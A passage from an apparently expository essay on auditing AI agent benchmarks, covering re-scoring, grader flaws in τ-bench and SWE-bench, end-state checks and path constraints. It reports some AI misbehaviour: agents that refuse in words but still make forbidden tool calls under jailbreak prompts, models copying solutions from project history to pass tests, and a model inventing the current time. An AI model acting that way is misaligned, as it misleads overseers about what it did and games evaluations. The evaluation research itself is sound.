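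Before changing anything, the auditor runs the original evaluator on episodes it has already scored to check that it reproduces the recorded verdicts. If any verdicts differ, the auditor has to find out why before going on, since the same fault would distort every later comparison. For the shop, the evaluator should return the same 60 passes and 30 fails on the 90 graded episodes.

When the evaluator is a judging model, re-scoring under the old criterion will reproduce the original scores only approximately. *A Contradiction Judge Counted Reported Teammate Errors as Hallucinations* (2026) re-scored the outputs of a group of cooperating agents because the original judge had counted errors against agents that were only reporting them. Three new judges labelled whether each output asserted an error itself or only attributed it to a teammate. When both assertions and attributions counted as errors,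 as they had originally, the majority of the new judges agreed with the original judge on 88.2% of the items. When only assertions counted, each new judge's agreement with the original was much weaker. Without the comparison under the old criterion, this weaker agreement could have been due to either the new criterion or the new judges.

An auditor re-scoring episodes should change one thing at a time. A new benchmark release often includes both new evaluator code and new task data, so the auditor should run the new code on the old data and the old code on the new data to learn which one changed the verdicts. The rule for combining several checks can also change. *Messier* (2026), a collection of episodes from many benchmarks, includes one where 0.17% of attempts pass if every check must succeed and 30.28% pass if half the checks are enough.

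At this stage, the shop's auditor leaves the code and data unchanged and tries to run the evaluator on the ten episodes it never examined. Four pass and three fail. The other three records end early and lack the final database and some of the tool calls, so the auditor can't run the evaluator or replay the actions and marks them "unknown".

The published results should include a table of old verdicts against new ones, because a net change in the score can hide many changes in both directions.

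| Recorded verdict | Now pass | Now fail | Now unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass (60) | 60 | 0 | 0 |
| Fail, graded (30) | 0 | 30 | 0 |
| Fail, ungraded (10) | 4 | 3 | 3 |

The tally is now 64 passes, 33 fails and 3 unknowns.

A person reads the record behind each changed verdict and decides whether the new verdict is right. The four new passes are correct, and in each one the agent also followed the rules that the evaluator does not check, such as refunding the original card. Nobody has yet reviewed the 60 older passes, so they may still include refunds to the wrong card.

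### An agent that the grader reached half the time

The ten ungraded refunds have a real counterpart. Liu audited two public leaderboards from their published files alone, without running an agent or calling a model. One was the Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL), for which Kapoor and colleagues ran the same models in different scaffolds (the prompts, tools and control code around a model) and released all the logs.

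Nine models ran τ-bench's airline tasks both in Tool-Calling, a scaffold written for the benchmark, and in the Generalist, which HAL built for several benchmarks. On the 41 of 50 tasks whose reference solution reads or changes the database, Liu found that the Generalist scored 13 points lower overall and trailed for eight of the nine models. Using a general-purpose agent appeared to lower scores substantially on specialised work.

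τ-bench grades an episode only when it formally ends. This happens when the agent calls a tool that closes the conversation, such as a transfer to a human, or when the simulated customer answers with a stop signal. The Generalist finishes its work, sends the customer one closing message and exits. The simulated customer usually doesn't reply with the signal, so the grader never runs, and the software stores a zero. Liu found that the grader had run on 98% of Tool-Calling's episodes and 51% of the Generalist's. The ungraded episodes ended on a message to the customer after a median of nine actions and had not run out of steps.

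Liu then graded the missing episodes by replaying the agent's actions in the version of τ-bench that HAL's set-up specifies and applying the benchmark's grading rule. The Generalist's accuracy on the 41 tasks rose from 0.30 to 0.43, while Tool-Calling's accuracy barely changed. The two agents, previously 13 points apart, were now tied.

The 0.43 still reflects the flaw in τ-bench that lets an agent pass some tasks by doing nothing. Most of the gain came from such tasks, where the reference solution only reads the database. Some of those recovered passes may be undeserved, but Tool-Calling was already scored with the same leniency, so the comparison is at least even. The tasks that require a change to the database are better evidence. On these, the Generalist's accuracy rose from 0.28 to 0.33, and the agent itself had made the required change in all 23 recovered passes. The 24 tasks that HAL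 left out of its cleaned version also have known faults, noted on HAL's page *τ-bench (airline, original)*, and re-scoring under the original rule does not correct them.

The results for single models are less certain, since each is based on only 40 to 82 Generalist episodes. After the correction, the Generalist still trails for seven of the nine models, often by a few points that could be chance. Grading every episode reversed 48 of the 351 pairwise orderings among the 27 runs of the two scaffolds. The scaffolds also differ in ways that grading cannot correct for. For example, Tool-Calling has the airline's policy in its prompt, while the Generalist must open a file to read it.

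### Who wrote each line of the record

To replay an agent's actions, Liu first had to identify them in the records. τ-bench lists every action executed in its environment. To compute the correct final database, its grader resets the data and executes the reference solution in the same environment, which adds the reference actions to the list. HAL stored this list as the agent's actions. Liu compared it with the tool calls in the raw model outputs and found the grader's actions in 68% of 2,334 airline records. In 58 of these records, the agent had made no tool calls, but the record showed the complete reference solution.

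Anyone who uses these records to study agents or train a model is partly using the grader's behaviour. Cutting off the end of each list doesn't fully solve the problem. When a Generalist episode ended with a transfer to a human, the scaffold added its closing message after the grader had run, which left the reference actions in the middle of the list. In the first audit, Liu looked for the grader's actions only at the end of each record and so missed 73 graded Generalist episodes. Liu later posted a correction.

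The same logs inflated HAL's cost figures. The logging software recorded some model calls twice, once for an outer layer of code and once for the inner layer it called, and the cost column added up both. Of 134 runs, 70 showed exactly twice the real usage and 46 showed the correct amount. One run listed at $149.98 had cost $74.99. Because the doubling affected only some runs, it distorted comparisons of accuracy against cost.

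A re-scoring that overturns published results needs strong evidence that the replay itself works, and Liu ran several checks.

- Running the grader again at the point where each graded episode had ended reproduced the recorded result in all 1,951 cases.
- Replaying the stored action lists as they stood reproduced the recorded result in only 70% of the records whose reference solution had at least two ordinary actions. Removing the grader's actions first raised this to 92%.
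- Replaying only the agent's own actions on graded episodes reproduced 97% of the results for Tool-Calling and 84% for the Generalist.
- HAL's copy of the reference answers differed from the specified version on three tasks. Liu scored against both, and the pooled results stayed the same.

The 84% agreement is the main weakness, because it is for the scaffold whose score changed. Nearly all the mismatches were episodes that the original grader passed and the replay failed, so if the replay makes the same error on the ungraded episodes, 0.43 is too low. The replay ran without the simulated customer, so these scores cover only the final database and the required output text.

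### Three re-scorings of τ²-bench

The scoring rule stayed fixed in the HAL audit, but for the second leaderboard, τ²-bench, Liu examined what happens when the rule changes. The benchmark's maintainers offer re-scoring to keep old results comparable after an update. Liu installed four versions of the software and re-scored public files under each, varying the evaluator code and the task data separately. Liu also checked one model's re-scored result against the official figure, and both were 24.74%.

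Release 1.0.1 corrected the grading of the banking tasks. The maintainers announced that scores from before and after the correction were not comparable, and they published both versions of the leaderboard. In Liu's re-scoring, no pass became a fail, and all of the score changes came from the evaluator code. The correction still reversed 4 of the 136 pairwise orderings among 17 submissions, and Gemini 3 Flash rose from ninth place to a tie for fifth. A legitimate and well-documented repair can therefore change a ranking, and a reader who compares a new score with an old one may mistake the repair for progress.

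Release 1.0.0 had changed the criteria for 14 of the 50 airline tasks but not the database or the policy. The changelog included the task fixes but no warning that scores from before and after the release might not be comparable. Re-scoring 800 episodes with the new criteria changed 77 verdicts, as described in the earlier example of errors cancelling. Individual models' scores changed by between −7 and +2.5 points, and GPT-4.1 mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet swapped places in the ranking.

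Re-scoring failed on four telecom files recorded in "solo" mode, in which the agent also operates the tools that normally belong to the customer. The re-scoring command detects this mode by checking for one agent name. The four files came from a closely related agent with a different name, so the command rebuilt the environment without the customer's tools, and every replayed call to those tools returned a "not found" message. The command printed a warning for each call but continued with a database that lacked the changes, and still reported a score. The four scores fell by 59 to 82 points, one of them from 0.99 to 0.17. A companion file with the recognised name kept its recorded score, which isolates the name check as the cause.

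An auditor who had first reproduced the recorded verdicts would have caught this fault at once. The same fault could cause a fall of only five points, which would be harder to notice.

### The maintainers' response and the proposed safeguards

Liu reported the HAL problems on 3 September 2026. On 7 October a maintainer replied that the team had reproduced all three in its own archive: the missing grades, the grader's actions and the doubled costs. HAL's website now describes the Generalist's airline scores as a lower bound that readers should not compare directly with Tool-Calling's. It also tells users to remove the reference actions from the records and says the costs are overstated unevenly. The archived numbers and files have not changed. As of 3 November the maintainers of τ-bench and τ²-bench had not replied to Liu's reports, and a volunteer's fix for the solo-mode fault was waiting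 for approval.

Liu proposes safeguards that each need only a few lines of code. Every score should come with the share of its episodes that reached the grader. Reporting "accuracy 0.30, graded 51%" would have stopped most readers from drawing conclusions about general-purpose agents. Software should label each recorded action with whoever produced it (agent, simulated customer or grader), and the grader should work in a separate environment. Every score should also come with the versions of the evaluator and the task data. When re-scoring, the software should list the verdicts that changed and stop with an error if too many replayed calls return something different from the original. To calculate costs, it should count each model call once and print the ratio of the raw total to the corrected one, since a ratio of exactly two suggests double counting. Corrections should be included in the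 downloadable archive, because a note on a website doesn't reach people who already have the files.

These measures would have exposed the errors that Liu found. It is less clear whether such errors are common elsewhere. Liu expects that they are, arguing that most interactive benchmarks start grading when an episode ends and that many run reference solutions in the agent's own environment. That is a good reason to check other benchmarks, but the evidence so far comes from two leaderboards.

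### What an agent would have done under different rules

Re-scoring a retained episode can show what verdict its actions deserve, but not what the agent would have done if the task had been different, because the agent chose each step based on what it had read up to then.

Suppose the shop decides that refusals must contain the fixed phrase and adds this to the agent's instructions. Re-scoring the old episodes would fail every refusal the agent gave in its own words. But the agent's instructions in those episodes didn't mention the phrase, and it might well have used the phrase if they had. The old records can only show how often the agent used the phrase unprompted.

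The same limit applies to repairs of the task. Terminal-Bench (2026) describes the repairs made for version 2.1 of the benchmark to the 28 defective tasks mentioned earlier. In one task, the instructions specified one dialect of the database language SQL but the tests were written for another, so the maintainers rewrote the task to use the first throughout. Re-scoring with the new tests might correctly pass an old attempt that had followed the instructions. Eight other tasks had given agents too little computing power or time for at least one valid approach. No new evaluator can recover what an agent would have produced with more, so the maintainers had to run the agents again.

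Repairing a tool raises this problem in the middle of an episode. In the τ²-bench defect described above, a tool sold data to a customer whose phone line was suspended. In a replay with the repaired tool, the purchase returns an error, but the replay continues with the actions the agent took when the purchase succeeded. A live agent would have seen the error and might have reactivated the line first. Liu and Lu note that an agent could react even to a smaller difference, such as a changed line of printed text. Giving a live agent the stored tool responses is not enough either, because, as *Replayable Financial Agents* (2026) notes, the agent may make a request that has no stored response.

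To find out, somebody has to run the agent under the new conditions. *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* argues that this is necessary whenever a researcher wants to blame a failure on something earlier in the episode. One new run per task is not enough, because an agent's results vary from run to run. Liu cites earlier work on coding agents in which changing the scaffold altered the outcome of about as many tasks as rerunning the same scaffold. A fair test therefore runs the agent several times under each set of conditions, old and new, and compares the results.

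## Required and prohibited end states

After re-scoring, the shop had 64 passes, 33 fails and 3 unknowns. The passes may still include episodes in which the agent changed something else in the shop's records, because the evaluator doesn't check for that.

An episode succeeds on its end state only if every required condition holds and no prohibited one does. A required state is a condition that must hold in the environment when the episode ends, for example that the lamp order has the status "refunded". A prohibited state is a condition that must not hold, such as a new delivery address on an order the customer never mentioned. Write $R$ for the set of required conditions and $Q$ for the set of prohibited ones. Then

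$$\text{success} \iff \big(\forall r \in R:\ r(\mathcal{E}_0,\mathcal{E}_f)\big)\ \wedge\ \big(\forall q \in Q:\ \neg q(\mathcal{E}_0,\mathcal{E}_f)\big).$$

The starting state $\mathcal{E}_0$ appears because many conditions concern changes, and the final database alone can't show whether an address is new.

The task's author writes down $R$, which is usually short. $Q$ is too large to list, since it includes every way of damaging data unrelated to the task. Evaluators differ mainly in how they handle $Q$.

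### Equality with one reference state

One solution is to require the whole final database to equal the one that a reference solution leaves behind. τ-bench and τ²-bench do this by comparing hashes (fingerprints of the contents) of the two databases. Any difference changes the hash, so this design prohibits every other end state without anyone having to list them. The comparison covers data unrelated to the task too, which doesn't fit the description in *Agent-Diff* (Pysklo, Zhuravel and Watson, 2026) of τ-bench as checking only the target state.

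But an equality check also rejects differences that don't matter. In *Benchmarking the Benchmarks*, Vaghasiya, Bhat and colleagues (2026) had three experts review 496 episodes from four tool-use benchmarks. One of these, the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL), compares the state of simulated software with an expected state. In a set of 50 BFCL tasks, the evaluator failed 25 episodes, 20 of them for a mismatch in state. Some of these were real failures, where the agent had left out a required action. Others failed only because of punctuation or a field irrelevant to the request, since the evaluator compared whole objects when the task concerned only part of them.

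Identical actions can leave different databases. In four of the AppWorld replays described earlier, Liu and Lu found that the same code had left different rows in the simulated phone app, including text messages and password-reset codes. An evaluator that required an exact match with the archived database would have rejected a rerun of the code that produced that database.

Equality is also too lenient when the reference solution changes nothing, as the do-nothing agent showed on τ-bench. Vaghasiya and colleagues report a similar case from τ²-bench. A customer asked to return two orders, the agent transferred the customer to a human without returning anything, and the episode passed because the expected database was also unchanged. They count this as a false pass, but their reviewers judged whether the agent had achieved the user's objective. If the policy didn't allow the return, leaving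 the database alone was correct, so the auditor needs to check the policy to decide whether the pass was false.

The comparison can also use the wrong database. *When Agent Evaluation Becomes Unreliable* (2026) describes a benchmark whose scoring function resets the agent's database, replays the reference solution in it and never restores it. The benchmark's own software was unaffected because it used the verdict the function returned and didn't read the database again. The study's software scored each episode separately after the session ended, so it compared the reference state with itself, and an agent that said goodbye without writing anything to the database passed the check.

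### Checking a few named conditions

The other common design checks a few named conditions and ignores everything else. AppWorld has 750 tasks in simulated versions of nine everyday apps, including Gmail and Venmo. *ProST* (2025) explains that AppWorld's evaluator tests the final database against several assertions handwritten for the task. Any outcome that satisfies them passes, however the agent reached it. This is why Liu and Lu's four replays got the same verdict as the originals despite the different rows. The shop's evaluator also uses this design, since it checks an order's status and amount.

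Vaghasiya and colleagues built a benchmark of this type, Tool-Veritas. A program tests conditions on the state after each turn, and a judging model rates only what the program can't, such as how clearly the agent confirmed an action. The judge can't overrule a failed condition. Experts agreed with 401 of 420 verdicts, and in all 19 disagreements the benchmark failed an episode that the experts passed. The absence of false passes is encouraging. But if the experts applied the same standard as in the audit, they judged whether the agent had achieved the user's objective, and an agent that did so but also damaged something else could have been passed by both the experts and the benchmark.

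Such damage is a side effect, a change beyond what the task called for. Named conditions catch a side effect only if somebody thought to name it. *Finding Side-Effect Loopholes in AppWorld and WorkArena Verifiers* (2026) tests how often evaluators miss side effects. The study edits a correct run to add an unwanted effect, replays it from a reset database and checks the result with the benchmark's own evaluator. In AppWorld, the edit repeats a write that should happen once.

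A separate check then establishes whether the unwanted effect occurred. AppWorld keeps a counter for each database table, which goes up with every row a write adds, updates or removes. The study compares the increases with those of the correct run. If the evaluator passes the episode and the counters show the extra write, the study records a confirmed false pass. In 33 AppWorld passes, the repeated call added no counted write, so the study left them unconfirmed. This caution is reasonable because some repeated calls change nothing, such as marking an order "refunded" a second time.

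An auditor can use the same counters to look for unintended changes in ordinary episodes. If a correct refund writes one row in the orders table and the agent wrote two, the agent made a change the refund didn't require. But the counters record only how many rows changed. An agent that refunds the wrong order writes the same number of rows as a correct one, so the auditor still needs the conditions on values.

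### Naming the permitted changes

Agent-Diff combines the strengths of the two designs. Its 224 tasks run in replicas of four workplace services (Slack, Box, Linear and Google Calendar). The evaluator saves the database before and after each episode and computes the difference $\Delta S$, a list of every inserted, deleted and updated row. The task's author writes assertions about that list, each giving the kind of change, the table, the required values of certain fields, and how many such changes to expect. The author also lists fields to ignore, such as the time of the last update.

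Every change in $\Delta S$ must then either match an assertion or involve only ignored fields. Pysklo and colleagues call this a closed-world invariant. If $\text{clean}(\Delta S)$ is 1 when there are no unexplained changes and 0 otherwise, and $A$ is the set of assertions, then

$$\text{Pass} = \text{clean}(\Delta S)\cdot \mathbb{1}[\text{every assertion in } A \text{ holds on } \Delta S].$$

Agent-Diff also reports a partial-credit score, which is the number of assertions that hold multiplied by $\text{clean}(\Delta S)$. A single unexplained change therefore reduces a task's score to zero, no matter how much of the work the agent did correctly.

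In one task, the agent must find two copies of a text file about Argentina's economic crisis and delete the misfiled one. If the other copy mentions Argentina, the agent must also tag it "Latin_America". The expected difference is one deleted file and one new tag. The agent can search for the files in any way, but it fails if it deletes both copies.

For the shop's lamp refund, a specification of this kind could look as follows.

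| Change in the shop's database | Status |
|---|---|
| The lamp order becomes "refunded", with a refunded amount of 40 dollars | Required |
| The lamp order's "last updated" time changes | Permitted |
| The agent writes a reason for the refund on the lamp order | Permitted |
| The refund log gains one entry, for the lamp order | Permitted |
| Any other row is inserted, deleted or altered | Prohibited |

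When the agent should decline, the required and permitted lists are both empty, and the evaluator still needs a separate check on what the agent told the customer. The shop's tables also don't record which card received the money. Only the arguments of the refund call include it, so no check on the final database can enforce the rule about the original card.

If the list of permitted changes is too short, the evaluator will wrongly fail some runs, just as an equality check would, for instance when an agent adds a harmless reason to the order. But a list that is too broad will make it miss damage. For example, a rule that ignores every "notes" field in the database would pass an agent that overwrote every customer's notes.

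It may also be unfair to prohibit everything unlisted if the agent's instructions don't include that rule. The shop's policy does include it. When a task has no such rule, most people would still count deleting an unrelated file as a failure, and few would object to a saved draft. Auditors should decide such cases in writing before counting how many verdicts each choice would change, because otherwise they may pick the rule that gives the more convenient score.

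An evaluator is also more useful if it reports which change caused a failure, because a mismatch between two hashes doesn't show whether the agent deleted a customer record or added a comma. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026) describes Thinkingbox, a benchmark of business workflows whose test program first detects that two databases differ and then reports which fields differ. The program rejects duplicate records and changes to unrelated objects, but doesn't require any particular sequence of steps.

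### Altering one field at a time

An auditor can test any of these designs on a saved final state without running an agent. The auditor takes the final database from an episode known to be correct, changes one field, runs the evaluator, restores the field, and then does the same for the next field. This extends the handwritten near-misses described earlier to the whole database. *Beyond Approved Actions* (2026) uses such changes to test a system that checks the database state an agent's actions produce. After replaying a set of approved actions, it adds one to a refund amount, a cart total or a booking price, or changes an account's email address.

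The next table shows some alterations to the lamp refund and the verdict each design would give.

| Alteration to a correct final database | Right verdict | Equality | Named conditions | Required and permitted changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The refunded amount is 41 dollars | Fail | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| The order's "last updated" time is a minute later | Pass | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| The reason for the refund has different wording | Pass | Fail | Pass | Pass |
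| The customer has a new email address | Fail | Fail | Pass | Fail |
| Another order has the status "cancelled" | Fail | Fail | Pass | Fail |

An equality check fails every altered database, so only alterations that should pass can expose its errors. If the evaluator checks named conditions instead, an auditor can find its errors with alterations that should fail. An auditor with little time can choose which alterations to test based on the type of check.

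The auditor should also insert and delete whole rows, because a duplicate refund is a new row rather than a changed field. Some faults appear only when two fields change together. Suppose an evaluator adds up a customer's refunds and checks that the total is 40 dollars. Changing any single amount changes the total, so the evaluator catches it. But an agent that refunds 30 dollars on the lamp and 10 on an unrelated order would pass.

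The shop's auditor replaces the check on refunds with the specification above, tests the new check with these alterations, and applies it to the 64 passes. In 58 of them, the database contains only required and permitted changes. In the other 6, the agent made the correct refund but also changed another order. The policy forbids any other change to the shop's records, so these 6 were false passes.

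Before recording these episodes as the agent's failures, the auditor checks the tool calls to see whether the agent made the changes, because something else might have. *Beyond Approved Actions* includes test cases in which the submitted database commands look right but an automatic rule inside the database alters further data. In the shop's six episodes, the agent had called a tool to edit the second order. The auditor has not yet changed the phrase check for refusals, so the earlier 33 fails stand. The tally is now 58 passes, 39 fails and 3 unknowns.

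### When the required state is wrong

Required conditions are easier to list than prohibited ones, but they can still be wrong, and one wrong condition is enough to fail a good episode. Vaghasiya and colleagues describe a customer who asks an agent to cancel two flight reservations and give the total cost of any other upcoming flights. The two remaining reservations cost 402 and 306 dollars, and the agent correctly answers 708. The database and all five expected actions also match the reference, but the episode fails because the evaluator searches the reply for "1628", a total that includes the flights the customer wanted to cancel.

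Audits of coding benchmarks have found many errors of this kind. SWE-bench Verified has two sets of tests, both hidden from the agent. The tests that fail before the repair define the required end state, and the others check for a prohibited one, in which the repair has broken something else.

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 of the benchmark's 500 tasks. OpenAI chose them because its model o3 had not solved them consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and the audit found serious flaws in the tests or description of 59.4% of the audited tasks.

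In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests enforced details that a correct repair doesn't need. One task is to make a program read Python's type hints when it draws diagrams. The tests import a function called `get_annotation`, which isn't named in the description, so a working repair that uses another name fails. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for behaviour that wasn't in the description. The description for one task covers a single bug in a mathematical function, but the tests come from a code change that fixed three bugs.

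OpenAI picked tasks that a model often failed, so the 59.4% doesn't apply to the rest of the benchmark, but the flawed tasks it found still make up about 16% of all 500. The flawed tasks also distort comparisons between models, because a model that saw the original fix in training may remember the unstated details. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the company considered almost impossible. In one, the tests required a parameter that the description didn't ask for, and the model's written reasoning shows that it knew of the parameter from the software's release notes.

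OpenAI also audited the 731 public tasks in SWE-Bench Pro, a newer benchmark it had recommended, and describes the procedure in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. An automatic filter processed the instructions, tests and past attempts, and flagged 286 tasks. AI agents then investigated each flagged task by running tests and reading the surrounding code, and a researcher made the final decision, judging 200 tasks broken (27.4% of the benchmark). A parallel review, in which five engineers examined each flagged task, found 249 broken (34.1%).

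In one task, the agent must write out the entries of a table of contents as text. The examples in the instructions have one space before the first vertical bar, but the hidden tests require two, so an agent that follows the instructions exactly fails.

OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks are broken and withdrew its recommendation. Hyrax's *SWE-Bench Pro Is Broken. So Is Your Procurement Logic* (2026) dates the withdrawal to July 8, 2026, less than five months after the recommendation. Both reviews covered only the flagged tasks, so they would have missed any defect that the filter missed. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a LessWrong post about a separate audit of the whole set, puts the share of unsolvable tasks at 15–24%. The two estimates are compatible because OpenAI's also includes tasks whose tests are too easy to pass.

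AI reviewers seem to have more trouble noticing tests that are too easy. The engineers reported tests that let incomplete work pass in 9.4% of the benchmark, while the review led by AI agents reported them in 4.1%. An auditor who relies on models to find defects may therefore get a list that overrepresents false fails.

In *UTBoost*, Yu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) looked directly for false passes by using GPT-4o to write additional tests for SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Lite, a 300-task subset of SWE-bench. They ran the new tests on the reference repair and on agents' repairs that had passed the original tests. When an agent's repair behaved differently from the reference, two of the researchers decided whether the original tests had been inadequate. One task requires a curve-fitting function to handle missing data in either of two variables, but the original tests covered only missing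 data in both. When the researchers added a test with data missing from one variable, a repair that had passed the original tests stopped with an error.

They found 36 tasks with inadequate tests. On those tasks, the new tests rejected 170 of the 599 repairs that had passed in Lite and 92 of the 584 in Verified. They also found that the program reading the test logs could mistake a comment for a test name if an entry ran over two lines. As a result, more than half the tasks in each set had errors in their lists of tests to check. Correcting this exposed 64 repairs that had wrongly passed in Lite and 79 in Verified, some of which the new tests had also caught.

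Together, the two repairs overturned 345 passes and changed the rank of 18 of the 44 agents on the Lite leaderboard and 11 of the 45 on the Verified leaderboard. Scores changed little. Amazon's agent, which had led Verified, fell from 55.0% to 53.6%, tying with a rival that fell from 54.2%. The new rankings reflect both the added tests and the corrected log reader, so they don't show how much weak tests matter by themselves.

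UTBoost's method also has some of the same problems as an equality check, because it treats the reference repair's behaviour as correct. A generated test might require behaviour that the reference happens to have but the task doesn't specify. The count of wrong passes therefore depends on how well the two researchers screened the tests. The method also needs at least one agent's repair that passes the original tests, so it can't examine tasks that no agent has solved.

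SWE-bench Verified thus has some tests that reject good repairs and others that accept bad ones. OpenAI looked mainly for the first kind of error and Yu and colleagues for the second, on different selections of tasks. Neither audit alone is enough to determine whether an agent's published score is too high or too low.

A model can also reach a correct end state by copying. The testing firm Artificial Analysis dropped SWE-Bench Pro from its rankings in mid-June because some models had copied the solution from the project's history, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*. Better tests of the final code would not have caught the copying, since the copied code was correct.

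### Milestones and minefields

*ToolSandbox*, a benchmark from Apple, specifies both required and prohibited events and checks for them throughout each episode (Lu, Holleis and colleagues, 2024). It has 1,032 scenarios and 34 tools, which an agent uses for tasks such as sending messages and setting reminders. One person wrote each scenario, and a second played the agent to check that the scoring worked.

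A milestone is an event that must happen. In one scenario, the user wants to send a text message while the phone's mobile service is off. The agent must switch the service on, look up the contact and call the messaging tool. The message database must then contain a message with exactly the right number and roughly the right text. After every turn, the software saves the state of the simulated phone. The evaluator scores the similarity of each turn to each milestone from 0 to 1, then assigns milestones to turns to get the highest average similarity, subject to any rules about order.

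A minefield is an event that must not happen. The evaluator looks for minefields in the same way and computes

$$\text{score} = \text{score}_{M+} \times \mathbb{1}[\text{score}_{M-} = 0],$$

where $\text{score}_{M+}$ is the result for the milestones and $\text{score}_{M-}$ the result for the minefields. Any match with a minefield reduces the whole score to zero, much as a side effect does in Agent-Diff.

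Lu and colleagues use minefields mainly for tasks that the agent can't complete. One task needs the current time, but no available tool provides it. The minefield is a call to the tool that calculates the difference between two times, because the agent would have to guess the current time to use it. GPT-4 made up the current time, called the tool and scored zero. Minefields work well for predictable mistakes like this one, but they are less useful against side effects in general, because whoever writes them has to foresee each side effect.

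### Safe replies with forbidden tool calls

Real agents sometimes refuse in words but act anyway, like the near-miss that paired the shop's refusal phrase with a refund. In *Mind the GAP*, Cartagena and Teixeira (2026) gave six models improper requests for confidential data in medicine, finance and four other fields. Many used jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards. Their evaluator scores the text and the tool calls separately. The text is safe if the agent's final reply refuses and contains none of the personal data planted in the environment. The tool calls are safe if the agent attempted nothing forbidden.

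In one episode, the agent replied that it had to follow data protection protocols, but it had called one tool to query clinical data and another to export a document, both with forbidden inputs. Cartagena and Teixeira call this combination of a safe reply and a forbidden call a GAP.

Masters and colleagues re-analysed the published records. Of 4,855 responses judged safe by their text, 1,002 (20.6%) came with forbidden tool calls, and 997 of those visibly refused the request. The original paper defines this combination and reports it for all six models, so Masters and colleagues are not quite right to present it as unexamined. The paper found 219 cases even when the models had instructions that stressed safety. The re-analysis adds the share of safe-looking replies that came with a forbidden call. Anyone relying on a text-only safety score needs that figure to judge how far to trust the score.

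The 20.6% includes attempted calls that a safeguard blocked, and the tools were mock versions, so it doesn't measure how often agents caused harm. In four of the six fields, any call to a data tool counted as forbidden. Because the evaluator scored the last reply, the figure also includes cases where an agent looked at the data and then declined to share it. Some of the models' instructions encouraged them to call tools first.

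Comparing databases would be a poor way to catch these cases, because the database stays the same after a blocked call or a call that only reads a patient's records. If the task forbids the agent to look at something, the evaluator has to check the tool calls.

### Prohibited states that the agent later reversed

A final snapshot also misses harm caused by actions the agent later reversed. Suppose an agent cancels the wrong order, notices the mistake and reinstates it. The final database may match that of a faultless episode, but the warehouse may have taken the parcel off the van, or the customer may have received an email about the cancellation.

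ToolSandbox can detect such a state if a minefield describes it, because it keeps a snapshot from every turn. The snapshots also capture required states that don't last. An agent that switches mobile service on, sends the message and switches the service off again still reaches the first milestone, although the final snapshot shows the service off. AppWorld's counters offer a simpler test. Cancelling an order and reinstating it are two writes, so the counter goes up by two even though the order ends as it began. *Where Knowledge and Authority Sit Changes What an Agent Benchmark Can Resolve* avoids the problem by giving agents in its 2026 benchmark no operation that restores an earlier state, so a forbidden write should still be visible at the end.

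Checking every intermediate state can wrongly fail an agent that would have reached the required end state. Vaghasiya and colleagues found BFCL episodes that the evaluator stopped and failed before the agent took the step that would have corrected the problem. Their own benchmark, Tool-Veritas, gives the agent a limited chance to repair a failed call and records first-attempt success separately from success after a repair.

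Whether a reversed change breaks the rules depends on the obligation. "The customer's other orders must be intact at the end" allows a mistake that the agent later corrects, but "never cancel an order without the customer's consent" does not. The shop's policy that nothing else may change could be read either way. Under the stricter reading, the final database is not enough to confirm the 58 remaining passes, so the auditor has to go through the tool calls.

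Some changes never reach the database. When an agent logs out, AppWorld adds the session's login token to a list of invalid tokens kept in memory. Liu and Lu point out that the recorded database changes therefore don't capture everything about who can still log in. An auditor who wants to prohibit such a change has to find out where the environment stores it and save that data too.

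## Constraints on the path to the end state

The shop's policy requires the customer to confirm the amount before the agent pays a refund. The final database can't show whether this happened. In the two episodes below, a customer asks for a refund on the 40-dollar lamp, and the agent takes the same actions in a different order in each.

| Step | Episode A | Episode B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The agent looks up the order | The agent looks up the order |
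| 2 | The agent asks the customer to confirm 40 dollars | The agent refunds 40 dollars to the original card |
| 3 | The customer confirms | The agent asks the customer to confirm 40 dollars |
| 4 | The agent refunds 40 dollars to the original card | The customer confirms |
| 5 | The agent says the refund is complete | The agent says the refund is complete |

Episode A follows the policy and episode B breaks it, but apart from timestamps, both start from the same database state and reach the same final state. An evaluator that reads only the initial and final states, $\mathcal{E}_0$ and $\mathcal{E}_f$, must therefore give both episodes the same verdict, so it will be wrong about one of them no matter how carefully the check is written.

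An evaluator can't detect a skipped check from the end state or the agent's last message when both are the same as they would have been with the check. In Mohammadi's simulated support desk, an agent can refund the correct amount without the required eligibility check and send the same reply it would have sent after checking. The refund tool still accepts the payment, as Mohammadi says a real payment system would.

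A path constraint is a rule about how the agent may reach the end state. Gao (2026), in *AgentEval*, lists what somebody should ask about a refund: whether money moved exactly once, whether only the authorised order changed, and whether the agent got a trusted answer before acting if it was unclear who owned the order. Gao defines success as meeting every such obligation. If $C$ is the set of path constraints and $\tau \models c$ means that the sequence of messages and tool calls satisfies $c$, then

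$$\text{success} \iff (\text{the end state is correct}) \wedge (\forall c \in C:\ \tau \models c).$$

### Five forms of path constraint

Linear temporal logic, a notation from software verification, makes such rules exact. *Specification-based Security Evaluation of Real-World Agents Tool-Calling under Long-Horizon Context Tasks* (2025) applies it to agents and adds four operators to the usual "and" and "not". Let $p$ and $q$ be statements that are true or false at each step of an episode.

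- $\mathrm{F}\,p$ (eventually) means that $p$ is true now or at some later step.
- $\mathrm{G}\,p$ (always) means that $p$ is true now and at every later step.
- $\mathrm{X}\,p$ (next) means that there is a next step and $p$ is true there.
- $p\ \mathrm{U}\ q$ (until) means that $q$ is true now or later, and $p$ is true at every step before that.

An episode satisfies a rule if the rule is true at step 1. The table applies one rule of each form to episode B.

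| Form | Rule for the refund agent | Notation | Episode B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Must happen | The agent tells the customer the outcome | $\mathrm{F}\,\text{told}$ | Holds, because of step 5 |
| Must never happen | The agent pays a different card | $\mathrm{G}\,\neg\text{othercard}$ | Holds, since the only payment goes to the original card |
| Must happen before something else | The customer confirms before any refund | $(\neg\text{refund}\ \mathrm{U}\ \text{confirm}) \vee \mathrm{G}\,\neg\text{refund}$ | Fails, because of step 2 |
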